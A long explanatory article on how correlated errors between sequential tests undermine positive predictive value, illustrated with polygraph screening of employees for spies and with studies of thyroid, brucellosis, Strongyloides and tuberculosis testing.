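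Overlap can raise the share of a group that fails both tests only as far as the lower of the two individual failure rates. Compared with independent tests, complete overlap therefore multiplies the combined rate by one divided by the higher individual rate. That is 1 ÷ 0.9, or 1.11, for spies and 1 ÷ 0.16, or 6.25, for loyal employees. Two sensitive tests already catch mostly the same spies, so overlap can add few more.

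Dependence between two tests can raise their combined sensitivity by a larger factor when each test is insensitive. Suppose everyone takes two strict polygraph tests, each of which flags 2 of the 10 spies and 39 loyal employees. If all errors are independent, an average of 0.4 spies and 0.15 loyal employees fail both, and the PPV is 72 per cent. If both tests catch the same 2 spies, while errors on loyal employees remain independent, the PPV rises to 93 per cent. In principle, dependence can improve the PPV of a series programme if it raises the combined sensitivity by a larger factor than it raises the combined false positive rate.

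Parallel testing, where one positive result is enough to flag someone, reverses these effects. Stryhn, Lind and colleagues (2000), in *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases*, point out that dependence among diseased animals lowers the sensitivity of parallel testing, while dependence among healthy ones lowers the specificity of series testing. Two independent polygraph-like tests used in parallel catch 9.6 spies and accuse about 2,940 loyal employees. If the tests' errors overlap completely in both groups, they catch 8 and accuse 1,598, the same as one test.

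### A measured loss of PPV in thyroid testing

In *Performance Assessment of Coupled Tests* (1994), Chiecchio, Malvano and colleagues compared the PPV of real pairs of tests with the PPV expected if the tests were independent. They measured thyroid hormones in 441 people with healthy thyroids and 112 with underactive ones. In one pair, one test measured the total amount of the hormone T3 in the blood and the other measured only the "free" part, which is not bound to proteins. Each test wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of the healthy people. The total T3 test caught 67 per cent of the patients and the free T3 test caught 78 per cent.

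Testing for the two hormones in series had a sensitivity of 62 per cent, compared with the 52 per cent that independence predicts. But in a population with 81 healthy people for every patient, the PPV was 35 per cent, when independence would have given 73.5 per cent. The researchers had expected dependence to raise sensitivity with almost no loss of specificity, because the correlation between the hormone levels was 0.81 among patients but only 0.28 among healthy people.

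The PPV was lower than independence predicts because 1.4 per cent of healthy people failed both tests, rather than about 0.2 per cent. This reduces specificity only from 99.8 to 98.6 per cent, a difference few readers of a test report would notice. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on about six of the 441 healthy people, compared with about one under independence. The 95 per cent interval for the PPV runs from 23 to 62 per cent, although even its upper end is below the figure for independence.

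When Chiecchio and colleagues included the correlation of 0.28 in a model that assumes bell-shaped distributions, the predicted PPV was 51 per cent, still well above the actual 35 per cent. They concluded that an average correlation across healthy people does not describe those with extreme results. Two hormone levels can be loosely related in most healthy people but closely related in the few with abnormal levels, and only those few produce false positives.

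Scores on two deception tests may hardly correlate for most honest people, while a few very frightened honest people score badly on both. Correlating everyone's scores would then understate the risk that an honest person fails both tests, so it is safer to count how many honest people fail both at the cut-offs examiners use.

Chiecchio and colleagues also suggest, as a rule of thumb, rejecting the assumption of independence if the correlation exceeds 0.3 or the tests' sensitivities or specificities are below 95 per cent. The healthy group in their T3 example falls just within both limits, with a correlation of 0.28 and specificities of 95.1 and 95.0 per cent. The rule would apply to this pair of tests only because of their results on patients. It is too lenient for judging false positives when the target is rare.

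### How many repeat tests are enough?

If one positive result is weak evidence, perhaps several are enough. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, by the McGill University physician Jacques Balayla, gives a formula for how many times a person must fail the same test before the PPV reaches a chosen target. Each positive result multiplies the odds by the test's likelihood ratio, so the question is how many multiplications it takes to get from the starting odds to the target odds:

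number of tests = ln(target odds ÷ starting odds) ÷ ln(likelihood ratio), rounded up,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

For the employees, the starting odds are 1 to 999 and the polygraph's likelihood ratio is 5. A PPV of 50 per cent means target odds of 1 to 1, so the formula gives ln(999) ÷ ln(5), or 4.3. This rounds up to five tests, as in the earlier table of repeated tests. A PPV of 95 per cent would take seven tests, and 99 per cent would take eight.

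After seven tests, only about 2 of the 10 spies would still be on the list. The paper's reference tables are of little direct use for spy screening because they start at a base rate of 2 per cent, twenty times the rate in the employee example.

Enough positive results will bring the PPV close to 100 per cent if the test's likelihood ratio is above 1. The paper's derivation wrongly gives the condition as a sensitivity above 50 per cent. The strict polygraph catches only 20 per cent of spies, but it flags so few loyal people that its likelihood ratio is about 51, and a second independent failure would be strong evidence of spying. If a test flagged 60 per cent of spies and 70 per cent of loyal employees, each failure would lower the probability that the person was a spy. The final formula is correct on this point, since it gives a meaningless negative number of tests when the likelihood ratio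 is below 1.

The more serious limitation is that the derivation assumes "independently conducted tests". Balayla acknowledges that the tests may not be independent. A test repeated soon afterwards under the same conditions, perhaps with the same person interpreting it, may not provide a new observation. He advises using a different test after the first positive result.

His earlier paper, *Derivation of Generalized Equations for the Predictive Value of Sequential Screening Tests* (2020), covers sequences of different tests and finds that the PPV again approaches 100 per cent as positive results accumulate. But the paper defines the tests in these sequences as statistically independent, so the result doesn't show that different tests are independent.

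### The ceiling on repeated testing

The formula is badly wrong if, as in the earlier example, 2 per cent of honest people fail every test. That is about 200 of the 9,990 loyal employees. Each test still catches 80 per cent of spies, and the tests miss spies independently of one another.

| Number of tests | Spies still flagged | Loyal employees still flagged | PPV | PPV if all errors were independent |
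|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 1,598 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 6.4 | 400 | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 5.1 | 228 | 2.2% | 11% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 204 | 2.0% | 38% |
| 5 | 3.3 | 200 | 1.6% | 76% |

The PPV peaks at 2.2 per cent after three tests and then declines. According to the formula, five tests should be enough to reach a PPV of 50 per cent, but here no number of tests would be enough. After ten tests, the PPV is back to about 0.5 per cent, the same as after the first test, and only one spy is left on the list.

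Another test raises the positive predictive value only if it flags a larger share of the remaining spies than of the remaining loyal employees. Each test flags 80 per cent of the spies who take it. The second test flags 25 per cent of the loyal employees who take it and the third flags 57 per cent, so both raise the value. By the fourth test, most of the remaining loyal employees are people who always fail, and the test flags 89 per cent of the loyal group. From then on, each test removes a larger share of the spies than of the loyal employees, and the value falls.

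Better sensitivity would help only up to a point. Suppose every spy failed every test. After enough tests, the list would consist of the 10 spies and the 200 loyal employees who always fail, a PPV of 4.8 per cent. In general,

highest possible odds = starting odds ÷ share of honest people who always fail.

Spies can make up more than half of the list only if the share of honest people who always fail is smaller than about 0.1 per cent, the base rate of spies. Ten such people among the 9,990 loyal employees would be too many. A validation study of a few hundred honest people could easily include nobody with a trait this rare.

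*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) reports the same rise and fall in a model of police line-ups. In a fair line-up, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one about 13 per cent of the time. One line-up in a hundred is biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, and each witness then has a 90 per cent chance of choosing him whether or not he is guilty. The prior probability of guilt is 50 per cent.

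The first few identifications make a suspect's guilt more likely. As more witnesses agree, however, a biased line-up becomes a better explanation for their agreement than a fair one, because even a guilty suspect would rarely be picked by everyone in a fair line-up. The probability of guilt never reaches 95 per cent and eventually falls towards 50 per cent. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

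In this model, the bias affects guilty and innocent suspects equally, so a long run of agreeing results is not evidence either way, and the probability of guilt returns to its starting value. In the employee example, the only people who always fail are loyal, so a long run of failures is evidence of innocence and the PPV eventually drops below the base rate.

An employee who passes one test can be more likely to be a spy than one who fails them all. If the agency gives all five tests to everyone, about 4 spies and 17 loyal employees fail exactly four, so 19 per cent of that group are spies, compared with 1.6 per cent of those who fail all five. A single pass rules out the most likely innocent explanation for the failures, which is that the employee belongs to the group that always fails. Gunn and his co-authors connect a similar result to a rule in ancient Jewish law, under which a defendant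 went free if every judge found him guilty of a capital crime.

This reversal depends on the assumption that some people are almost certain to fail. If the unlucky 2 per cent failed each test 70 per cent of the time, less often than spies do, further testing would eventually separate the two groups. In the model by Gunn and colleagues, confidence also recovers if the test can still discriminate to some degree after the hidden failure. But the recovery can be too slow to matter. The list would contain as many spies as loyal employees only after about 23 tests, and by then it would probably be empty.

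### Two tests compared with one stricter test

An agency can falsely accuse fewer loyal employees without adding a second test by requiring stronger signs of deception on the first. To compare the two approaches fairly, it should set the single test's cut-off so that both produce the same number of false accusations, and then count the spies each catches.

The comparison needs a model of how sensitivity falls as the cut-off gets stricter. In the National Research Council's bell-curve model, an accuracy index of 0.90 places the centres of the honest and deceptive curves 1.81 standard deviations apart. That distance and the share of honest people who exceed a cut-off determine the share of deceptive people who exceed it. The result depends on the assumed shape of the curves, because almost every study the Council reviewed supplied only one or two points for estimating the polygraph's accuracy.

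The next table compares two polygraph-like tests, each at the loose setting, with a single polygraph at a stricter setting. The correlation between the two tests' errors is the same among spies as among loyal employees.

| Correlation (phi) in both groups | Loyal employees flagged by either approach | Spies caught by two tests (of 10) | Spies caught by one stricter test (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
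| 0 | 256 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.3 | 659 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 927 | 7.2 | 6.9 |

With independent errors, adding a second test catches about two more spies than changing the cut-off does, for the same number of false accusations. The advantage shrinks to 0.7 of a spy at a correlation of 0.3, and to 0.3 of a spy at a correlation of 0.5. The agency would have to give 1,606 second tests to get that small benefit, while changing the cut-off requires no extra tests.

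These figures include the extra spies that correlation keeps on the list. If the tests' errors are correlated only among loyal employees, the two-test sequence catches 6.4 spies at every level of correlation. The stricter single test then does better once phi among loyal employees passes about 0.35. At 0.5, the single test catches 6.9 spies without flagging more loyal employees than the sequence does.

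The result is different when the second test is much more accurate than the first. If the investigation follows the polygraph and wrongly flags only people the polygraph wrongly flagged, the sequence still catches 7.2 spies while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of loyal employees. A polygraph used alone, and made strict enough to wrongly flag only 1 per cent of loyal employees, would catch 3 spies.

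## Confirmatory tests in medicine and how their dependence is measured

The detailed investigation in the employee example was idealized, but some real confirmatory tests in medicine do clear most of the people a screen wrongly flags. Others mostly repeat the screen's mistakes, and in some cases doctors and vets have measured how often this happens.

### A biopsy compared with a second blood test

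A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast, on which a cyst, a scar or a harmless lump can look much like a tumour. In a biopsy, a doctor removes a small piece of the suspicious area and a pathologist examines the cells under a microscope. The cells of a cyst look different from those of a tumour, so the biopsy rules out cancer in most of the women whom the mammogram wrongly flagged. Biopsies can also be wrong, because the needle can miss a tumour and some cells are hard to classify, but these errors mostly have different causes from those of a mammogram.

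Suppose the screen is a blood test for antibodies, the proteins that the immune system makes in response to an infection. A positive result means the blood contains antibodies that attach to some part of a germ. If a different germ has a similar part, someone who has caught that germ may also test positive. A second antibody test aimed at the same part will probably give the same false positive, even if another laboratory runs it on other equipment.

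Some confirmatory tests fall between these two. For latent tuberculosis, an infection without symptoms, Fanshawe and colleagues describe a sequence in which only people with a positive skin test get a blood test, the interferon-gamma release assay. Both tests measure the immune system's reaction to proteins from the bacterium, not the bacterium itself. But the BCG vaccine can make the skin test positive without affecting the blood test, which uses proteins that the vaccine lacks, so the blood test can clear vaccinated people who had a false positive on the skin test. A confirmatory test doesn't have to examine the disease directly if it is unaffected by the usual causes of false positives on the screen.

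### Two blood tests for brucellosis in cattle

Brucellosis is a bacterial disease that people can catch from animals. Eradication programmes test cattle for antibodies to the bacterium, *Brucella*, and kill the animals that test positive. They usually use the rose bengal test followed by the complement fixation test, and count an animal as infected only if both are positive.

Mainar-Jaime, Muñoz and colleagues (2005), in *Specificity dependence between serological tests for diagnosing bovine brucellosis in Brucella-free farms*, examined this sequence in 125 cows from herds that had no brucellosis but a known problem with false positives. The cause was another bacterium, *Yersinia enterocolitica* O:9, whose surface resembles that of *Brucella*. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

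| Healthy cows | Complement fixation positive | Complement fixation negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose bengal positive | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| Rose bengal negative | 1 | 107 | 108 |
| Total | 7 | 118 | 125 |

Six of the 17 healthy cows that failed the first test also failed the complement fixation test, a second-stage false positive rate of 35 per cent. The complement fixation test flags only 5.6 per cent of healthy cows overall, so if the errors were independent, about one cow would have failed both tests. The covariance is 83 per cent of its maximum possible value, and phi is about 0.51. Mainar-Jaime and his colleagues' explanation seems sound. Both tests use the same whole *Brucella* cells to catch antibodies, and both mainly detect the same class of antibody.

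The specificity of the sequence was 95.2 per cent, instead of the 99.2 per cent expected if the tests' errors were independent. Suppose the programme tested 10,000 cattle from herds like these, 10 of them infected, and both tests detected every infected animal. With independent errors, it would kill about 76 healthy cattle, and 12 per cent of the animals killed would be infected. With the overlap in errors found in the study, it would kill about 480 healthy cattle, and only 2 per cent of the animals killed would be infected.

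The study also paired each of these tests with a third antibody test, the competitive ELISA.

| Pair of tests | Healthy cows expected to fail both if errors are independent | Healthy cows that failed both (of 125) | Covariance as a share of its largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose bengal and complement fixation | 1.0 | 6 | 83% |
| Rose bengal and competitive ELISA | 2.3 | 6 | 25% |
| Complement fixation and competitive ELISA | 1.0 | 5 | 67% |

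The rose bengal test and the competitive ELISA have by far the weakest dependence, but as many healthy cows test positive on both as with the standard pair. Each of the two tests wrongly flags 17 cows, so more false positives can coincide.

Mainar-Jaime and colleagues concluded that a single, better test might be preferable in such herds. A fourth antibody test, the indirect ELISA, flagged none of the 125 healthy cows and 98.9 per cent of the 189 infected ones. The researchers chose its cut-off using the same blood samples, which somewhat favours it in this comparison. Even so, the lower end of the 95 per cent interval for its specificity is 97.1 per cent, higher than the standard sequence's 95.2 per cent.

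A validation study in herds without the *Yersinia* problem would not have revealed this dependence. According to the paper, the rose bengal and complement fixation tests would both have had a specificity of 100 per cent in healthy cattle from such herds, so they would have had no false positives to share. Similarly, two deception tests could appear faultless in a trial with relaxed volunteers and still make many of the same errors with frightened suspects.

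### Dependence in other diseases

Stryhn and colleagues calculated covariances from published data on three animal diseases: toxoplasmosis and brucellosis in pigs, and Johne's disease, a chronic intestinal infection, in cattle. *Log-linear and logistic modeling of dependence among diagnostic tests* (2000) analysed the same three diseases, for which researchers knew each animal's true status and had used at least five tests. The dependent pairs were blood tests whose errors were moderately to highly dependent on infected animals, and some pairs also shared errors on healthy ones. These diseases were chosen partly because their tests were known to be dependent, so the results don't show how common such dependence is.

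Mainar-Jaime and colleagues report that similar pairs of brucellosis tests were about as dependent in pigs as in their cattle study. This suggests that the dependence comes from what the tests measure rather than from the species. At that level of dependence, using two tests in sequence is hardly more specific than using the better one alone. In the cattle study, the complement fixation test alone flagged seven healthy cows, and adding the rose bengal test cleared one of them.

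Stryhn and his co-authors' paper also relates the covariance to Cohen's kappa, which many medical studies publish. Among healthy animals,

covariance = kappa × [f₁(1 − f₂) + f₂(1 − f₁)] ÷ 2,

where f₁ and f₂ are the two false positive rates. The standard brucellosis pair has a kappa of 0.46 among the healthy cows, which gives a covariance of 0.040. The conversion requires a kappa calculated from healthy animals alone. A kappa for a whole herd also includes the tests' agreement about which animals are infected.

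Dependence between tests can vary widely within a single area of medicine. Chiecchio and colleagues, whose thyroid study measured a large loss of PPV, calculated the correlation between every pair of five hormone tests. The correlations were between 0.0 and 0.3 among healthy people, but mostly between 0.5 and 0.9 among patients. The researchers suggest that healthy people's hormone levels differ for many individual reasons, while a disease changes several hormone levels together as it worsens or improves. The exception was thyrotropin in patients with overactive thyroids. Its correlations with the other hormones were close to zero, mainly because most of these patients had too little of it for the test to measure.

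The high correlation among patients matters most in parallel testing. If the total T3 and free T3 tests erred independently, at least one would catch 92 per cent of patients with underactive thyroids. The actual figure was 83 per cent, because the two tests tended to miss the same patients.

Among healthy people, the correlation between two tests was a poor guide to how many false positives they shared. Free T3 and free T4 had almost the same correlation as total T3 and free T3, but only about one healthy person tested positive on both, compared with six for the other pair. One is close to the number expected if the errors were independent. With 81 healthy people for every patient, the PPV after two positive results would be roughly 80 per cent for free T3 and free T4, compared with 35 per cent for total T3 and free T3. Part of this gap is due to the free T4 test being more accurate than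 the total T3 test. The counts are also very small.

### Why two tests cannot reveal their own dependence

All these measurements relied on knowing who was really ill. When nobody knows, two tests do not provide enough information to calculate their dependence.

Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, give the example of 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada who took two tests for *Strongyloides*, a parasitic worm. The tests were a stool examination, in which a technician looks for the parasite under a microscope, and serology, a blood test for antibodies.

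| Refugees | Stool positive | Stool negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serology positive | 38 | 87 | 125 |
| Serology negative | 2 | 35 | 37 |
| Total | 40 | 122 | 162 |

The stool examination suggests that 25 per cent of the refugees were infected, and serology suggests 77 per cent. The table has four counts, but only three can vary freely once the total is known. There are at least five unknowns: the share of refugees who were infected, and the sensitivity and false positive rate of each test. If the tests may share errors, there are two more, the covariance between the tests among infected people and the covariance among uninfected people, which makes seven.

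Many explanations therefore fit the table equally well. The stool examination may always be right, in which case serology wrongly flags 87 of 122 uninfected people, or serology may always be right and the stool examination misses 87 of 125 infected people. All 162 refugees could even have been infected, with both tests missing many of them, but only if the tests share errors. With independent errors, about 31 people would then have tested positive on both tests, not 38.

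So the agreement in the table could come entirely from some refugees being infected and others not, or entirely from shared errors. Testing a million refugees would give more precise percentages, but it would not show which explanation is right.

Adding tests helps only if researchers assume that the errors are independent, or at least limit how they can depend on each other. Wang and colleagues report that K tests give 2ᴷ − 1 free numbers, but that there are 2ᴷ⁺¹ − 1 unknowns if every kind of dependence is possible.

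| Number of tests | Free numbers in the data | Unknowns if errors are independent | Unknowns if any dependence is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 31 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 63 |

The last column grows quickly because researchers can count the people with each pattern of results but don't know how many people in each group are really ill. One number is therefore missing for each pattern, which makes four with two tests and 32 with five.

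Another approach is to use two tests in two populations with different base rates. This gives six free numbers for six unknowns, since each population has its own base rate but the tests' accuracy is the same in both. *Latent class evaluation of the performance of serological tests*, which applies the method to brucellosis in Tanzanian livestock, lists conditional independence as one of its three core assumptions. Without that assumption, there are two more unknowns. A third population would not supply the missing information, because it is another mixture of the same two groups, infected and uninfected, and its results would add little beyond the proportions of that mixture.

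### Filling the gap with expert opinion

Dendukuri and Joseph make up for the missing information with Bayesian statistics. Before looking at the data, the analyst chooses a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of an unknown is. The data then rule out some combinations of values and make others more likely, which produces the posterior distribution.

The data provide only three independent numbers for estimating seven unknowns, so the method needs real prior information about at least four of them. Specialists in tropical disease at McGill University used earlier studies and clinical opinion to give plausible ranges for four, the sensitivity and specificity of each test. The share of refugees infected could take any value. The covariances could range from zero to their maximum, which excludes negative correlations.

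The table shows the results, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets and specificities converted to false positive rates.

| Quantity | Experts' range | Estimate assuming independence | Estimate allowing shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of refugees infected | Any value | 76% (52–91) | 85% (54–99) |
| Stool examination: sensitivity | 7–47% | 31% (22–44) | 27% (19–39) |
| Stool examination: false positive rate | 1–11% | 4% (1–9) | 7% (3–14) |
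| Serology: sensitivity | 63–92% | 89% (80–95) | 83% (73–92) |
| Serology: false positive rate | 4–69% | 33% (5–64) | 33% (7–70) |

Once the model allows for shared errors, both tests look less sensitive and the infection looks more common. If the tests tend to miss the same people, more infected people will have tested negative on both. When Dendukuri and Joseph set both covariances to their largest possible values, the estimated share of infected refugees rose to 91 per cent.

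The data provided very little information about the dependence. At the centre of the experts' ranges, the covariance could be anywhere from 0 to 0.05 among infected people and from 0 to 0.035 among uninfected people. The estimates were 0.03 and 0.02, close to the middle of these intervals, where the analysis started. Serology's false positive rate is as uncertain after the analysis as before it.

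The result also depends on which experts supply the prior. The interval for the share infected was 76 to 99 per cent with a prior from experts who trusted serology, and 53 to 99 per cent with a prior from experts who did not. Dendukuri and Joseph write that "any extrapolation to the truth involves a leap of faith". The difference between the intervals would remain however many refugees took the tests, whereas more data normally reduces the influence of the prior.

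They also tried a model in which each person has a hidden "intensity", such as the severity of the infection, that affects both tests. This gave a similar estimate of 82 per cent infected, so the result did not depend much on how they modelled the dependence between the tests.

Their method works best for checking how far a conclusion would change if the tests shared errors. The conclusion that at least about half the refugees were probably infected held in every variation they report in detail, which is useful for a public health official to know. The method could not establish how many uninfected people would fail both tests, the number that matters most when the target is rare.

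A third test does not necessarily solve the problem. *Estimation of Sensitivity and Specificity of Bacteriology, Histopathology and PCR* used three confirmatory tests for tuberculosis on 697 cattle from three populations. Bacteriology and PCR both look for the bacterium, so the researchers tried models with different amounts of dependence between these two tests. Models in which the covariance was 30, 40 or 50 per cent of its maximum fitted the data about equally well. But models with more dependence gave lower estimates of the specificity of bacteriology and PCR, and higher estimates of the specificity of histopathology (the examination of tissue under a microscope).

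### How shared errors can look like accuracy

Wrongly assuming independence can do more than make an estimate uncertain. It can make two poor tests look like good ones.

*Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (Torrance, 1994) studied a common method for estimating accuracy when nobody knows who is ill. The method finds the base rate and error rates that best explain the pattern of agreement between tests, or between observers such as doctors. The standard version assumes that errors are independent. Torrance applied it to artificial data in which two of three observers shared errors, and compared the estimates with the true values.

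In one set of simulations, each observer missed 10 per cent of ill people and wrongly flagged 25 per cent of healthy ones. The table shows the estimates at the strongest dependence simulated, which corresponds to a phi of 0.5 among healthy people and 0.2 among ill ones.

| Quantity | True value | Estimate when 5% are ill | Estimate when 40% are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 5% or 40% | 17.6% | 42.4% |
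| False positive rate of the two dependent observers | 25% | 12.9% | 16.2% |
| False positive rate of the independent observer | 25% | 23.0% | 29.5% |
| Ill people missed by the two dependent observers | 10% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Ill people missed by the independent observer | 10% | 47% | 19.9% |

When only 5 per cent of people are ill, the two dependent observers appear to catch every case and to give half as many false positives as they really do. The independent observer is equally accurate but appears to miss nearly half the cases. This is because the method assumes that the observers' errors are independent. When both dependent observers wrongly flag a healthy person, the method often classifies that person as ill. If the independent observer correctly clears the same person, the method then counts a missed case.

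In a two-stage programme, an analyst using these estimates would calculate that 93 per cent of people flagged by both dependent observers are ill, when the true figure is 22 per cent.

The bias was worst when the condition was rare and the false positive rate was high, a combination Torrance points out is typical of population screening. Adding an independent fourth observer reduced the bias. Having four observers also makes it possible to check whether the assumption of independence fits the data, which can't be done with three because the method uses all seven degrees of freedom to make its estimates.

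### What happens when only flagged people take the second test

Series testing also leaves a gap in the evidence, because people who pass the screen never take the confirmatory test. Researchers who use the confirmatory test to judge the screen therefore check only some of the screen's results, which causes a distortion called verification bias.

Suppose the agency in the employee example investigates the 1,606 people who failed the polygraph and makes no mistakes. It finds 8 spies but misses the 2 among the 8,394 employees it doesn't investigate. The polygraph then seems to have caught all the spies, when it caught only 8 of 10. Its measured false positive rate is still nearly right, because counting 2 spies as loyal barely changes the total of 9,990 loyal employees. When the target is rare, verification bias mostly makes the screen look more sensitive than it is.

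A related problem arises when only people who fail the first test take the confirmatory one. In the repeated bowel cancer test that Fanshawe and colleagues analysed, the second test flagged about half of the cancer-free patients who had failed the first. From that figure alone, researchers could not have told whether the test wrongly flags half of all healthy people or tends to flag the same ones twice. But the hospitals also retested patients who had passed, and only 4 per cent of them failed the second test, which shows that the test tends to flag the same people twice.

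An agency that always uses the same two tests in the same order can calculate its false accusations without this information if it can find out which flagged people were honest. It needs only the second-stage false positive rate. But that rate may not apply if the agency changes the screen, and the agency still won't know how accurate the confirmatory test is in the general population.

One solution is to give the confirmatory test to a random sample of people who passed the screen. Investigating a tenth of the 8,394 employees who passed the polygraph would be enough to estimate how often the investigation wrongly flags such people. But the sample would contain, on average, only 0.2 of the 2 spies who passed, so the agency would most likely find none and learn almost nothing about the polygraph's sensitivity.

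Statisticians have also tried to fill the gap with assumptions. One, which Fanshawe and colleagues call homogeneous dependence, is that a positive result on one test raises the chance of a positive result on the other by the same factor in ill people as in healthy ones. This was far from true in the thyroid data, where the factor for total T3 and free T3 was about 1.2 among patients and nearly 6 among healthy people. An analyst who applied the patients' factor to healthy people would have missed most of the shared false positives.

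### Current practice

Sequences of tests are now normal in medicine. Fanshawe and colleagues cite a review of 22 diagnostic pathways in British-style health technology assessments, which inform decisions about what a health service should pay for. Sixteen of the pathways contained more than one test. Researchers often measure each test's accuracy in a separate study with different patients, so nobody has observed how often both tests are wrong about the same patient.

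Few researchers have addressed dependence between tests when combining the results of several studies. Fanshawe and colleagues describe one exception, an analysis of two tests for blood clots, the D-dimer blood test and the Wells score (a checklist of symptoms and risk factors). In that analysis, the strength of the dependence affected whether using the tests together was good value for money.

When the dependence is unknown, the review recommends checking how the results change across all the values it could take. For the standard brucellosis pair, the published false positive rates alone are consistent with zero to seven of the 125 healthy cows testing positive on both tests, so the specificity of the sequence must lie between 94.4 and 100 per cent. Reporting only the figure that assumes independence, 99.2 per cent, would not show that the true value might be 95.2 per cent.

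Fanshawe and colleagues found many methods for analysing test sequences, but few come with easy-to-use software. Their simplest recommendation, which requires no special software, is that researchers who give two tests to the same people should publish the full table of results separately for those with and without the disease. These eight numbers are enough to calculate each test's accuracy and the covariance between the tests in each group.

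## Follow-up tests in polygraph screening

Doctors can measure how often two tests wrongly flag the same person because they can usually find out who was ill. Agencies that screen their staff with a polygraph seldom learn who was lying, and the follow-up they give to people who fail is often another polygraph test. How many honest people the second test clears depends on why they failed the first.

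### Retests and confirmations

A retest repeats the same measurement, so it corrects only chance errors, such as those from a cough during an important question. A confirmation uses different evidence, which the cause of the first error could not have affected. If a loyal employee failed because questions about spying frighten her, she will probably be frightened again during a retest, but her fear does not affect her bank records.

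Retests are most useful for unclear results. Handler, Nelson and Blalock (2008), in the journal of the American Polygraph Association, describe a 1998 experiment by the US Department of Defense Polygraph Institute. About 15 per cent of the results were inconclusive at first. After further testing, only 2 per cent of innocent participants and none of the guilty ones still had inconclusive results. An inconclusive score lies between the cut-offs for passing and failing, where a little noise can change the outcome, so a second test helps. People who fail clearly are more likely to have a lasting reason for failing, so a second test of the same kind helps less.

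### The successive hurdles procedure

In 1955, the psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen discussed giving tests as "successive hurdles" in a paper on how base rates limit the value of psychological tests. Krapohl and Stern applied the idea to lie detection in *Principles of Multiple-Issue Polygraph Screening* (2003), using medical screening as their model.

The first test is a multiple-issue examination, which asks about several kinds of wrongdoing in one sitting because there is no particular incident to investigate. Examiners use it mainly to test job applicants, monitor convicted sex offenders and look for spies among staff. Only people who don't pass go on to discuss the questions with the examiner and then take a second polygraph test with narrower questions. Krapohl and Stern want the first test to be sensitive, and accept that some truthful people will have to take the second.

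Follow-up polygraph testing is series testing, so the second test can only remove people from the list of those flagged by the first. It falls between a retest and a confirmation because it uses different questions with the same instrument.

### Does a different technique make different errors?

Krapohl and Stern recommend using a different polygraph technique for the second test, so that fewer of the first test's errors carry over. To judge this advice, we need to know how examiners decide that someone is lying.

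No bodily reaction is unique to lying, so examiners compare reactions to two kinds of question. A relevant question is about the matter under investigation, such as "Did you steal that classified document?" A comparison question is about something vaguer, such as whether the person has ever stolen anything. Examiners expect liars to react more strongly to the relevant questions and honest people to react more strongly to the comparison questions. In a probable-lie test, the examiner assumes most people will lie on the comparison questions, or at least worry about them. In a directed-lie test, the examiner tells the person to lie on the comparison questions.

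Switching from one technique to the other could correct some errors. Suppose an honest applicant has rarely done anything wrong. She hardly reacts when the examiner asks whether she has ever stolen anything, so her mild reaction to the relevant question looks large by comparison, and she fails. A directed-lie test might clear her, because it doesn't depend on her having something to hide.

Switching techniques would not help an honest applicant who is terrified of losing his career over a false accusation, because he reacts strongly to the relevant question whichever comparison question comes before it. *Testing the Limits of Evidence Based Polygraph Practices* attributes the reactions that examiners look for to a mixture of the mental effort of lying and emotion about the act or its possible consequences. Both techniques record these reactions with the same sensors.

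The benefit of switching therefore depends on how many false positives come from the technique and how many from the person. Suppose that half of the 1,598 loyal employees who failed the polygraph at its loose setting would fail any polygraph test because of fear. The other half failed for reasons specific to the first technique, and are no more likely to fail the second than other employees without that fear.

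With these assumptions, the second test clears about 730 loyal employees and leaves about 870 on the list, which raises the PPV from 0.5 to 0.7 per cent. If the errors were independent, only 256 loyal employees would remain and the PPV would rise to 2.4 per cent. Changing technique is better than repeating a test that everyone would fail again, but correlated errors remove most of the benefit of an independent second test.

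The equal division is invented. Whatever the real division is, Krapohl and Stern's advice is sensible, because a new technique is unlikely to share more errors with the first test than a repeat of the same technique would. But following it does not by itself justify multiplying the two tests' error rates.

Krapohl and Stern also argue that changing technique makes it harder for people to hide countermeasures, the tricks that liars use to pass, such as tensing a muscle during the comparison questions. This benefit is doubtful if the change is between probable-lie and directed-lie questions. Handler and his co-authors argue that people would use the same countermeasures against both. Changing technique also can't catch a spy whose countermeasures work on the first test, because people who pass that test don't take the second.

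### Can the first test show what to ask next?

A narrower second test is useful only if the examiner knows which topic to focus on. If someone reacts most strongly to a question about sabotage, the examiner would naturally follow up with a test about sabotage, which examiners call "breaking out" the question. *The Detection of Deception for Multiple Issues* (Barland, Honts and Barger, 1990) tested the assumption that the strongest reaction shows which topic the person is lying about.

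The subjects were 100 army trainees with an average age of 20. Some were innocent, and the others committed one, two or three mock crimes: stealing a "classified" document, photographing "classified" equipment and smashing a piece of it. Thirteen instructors from the Polygraph Institute then tested them. Half took a single test covering all three crimes, and half took three tests in a row, each about one crime. The examiners added up the scores for each relevant question. A person failed with a total of −3 or lower on any of these questions, and passed only with +3 or higher on all of them.

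| Group and type of test | Passed | Inconclusive | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent, one multiple-issue test | 6 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Innocent, three single-issue tests | 5 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| Guilty, one multiple-issue test | 2 | 11 | 26 | 39 |
| Guilty, three single-issue tests | 3 | 4 | 31 | 38 |

The examiners were good at detecting that a trainee was guilty of something. Excluding inconclusive results, 92 per cent of guilty trainees and 21 per cent of innocent ones failed. The differences between the two types of test were not statistically significant.

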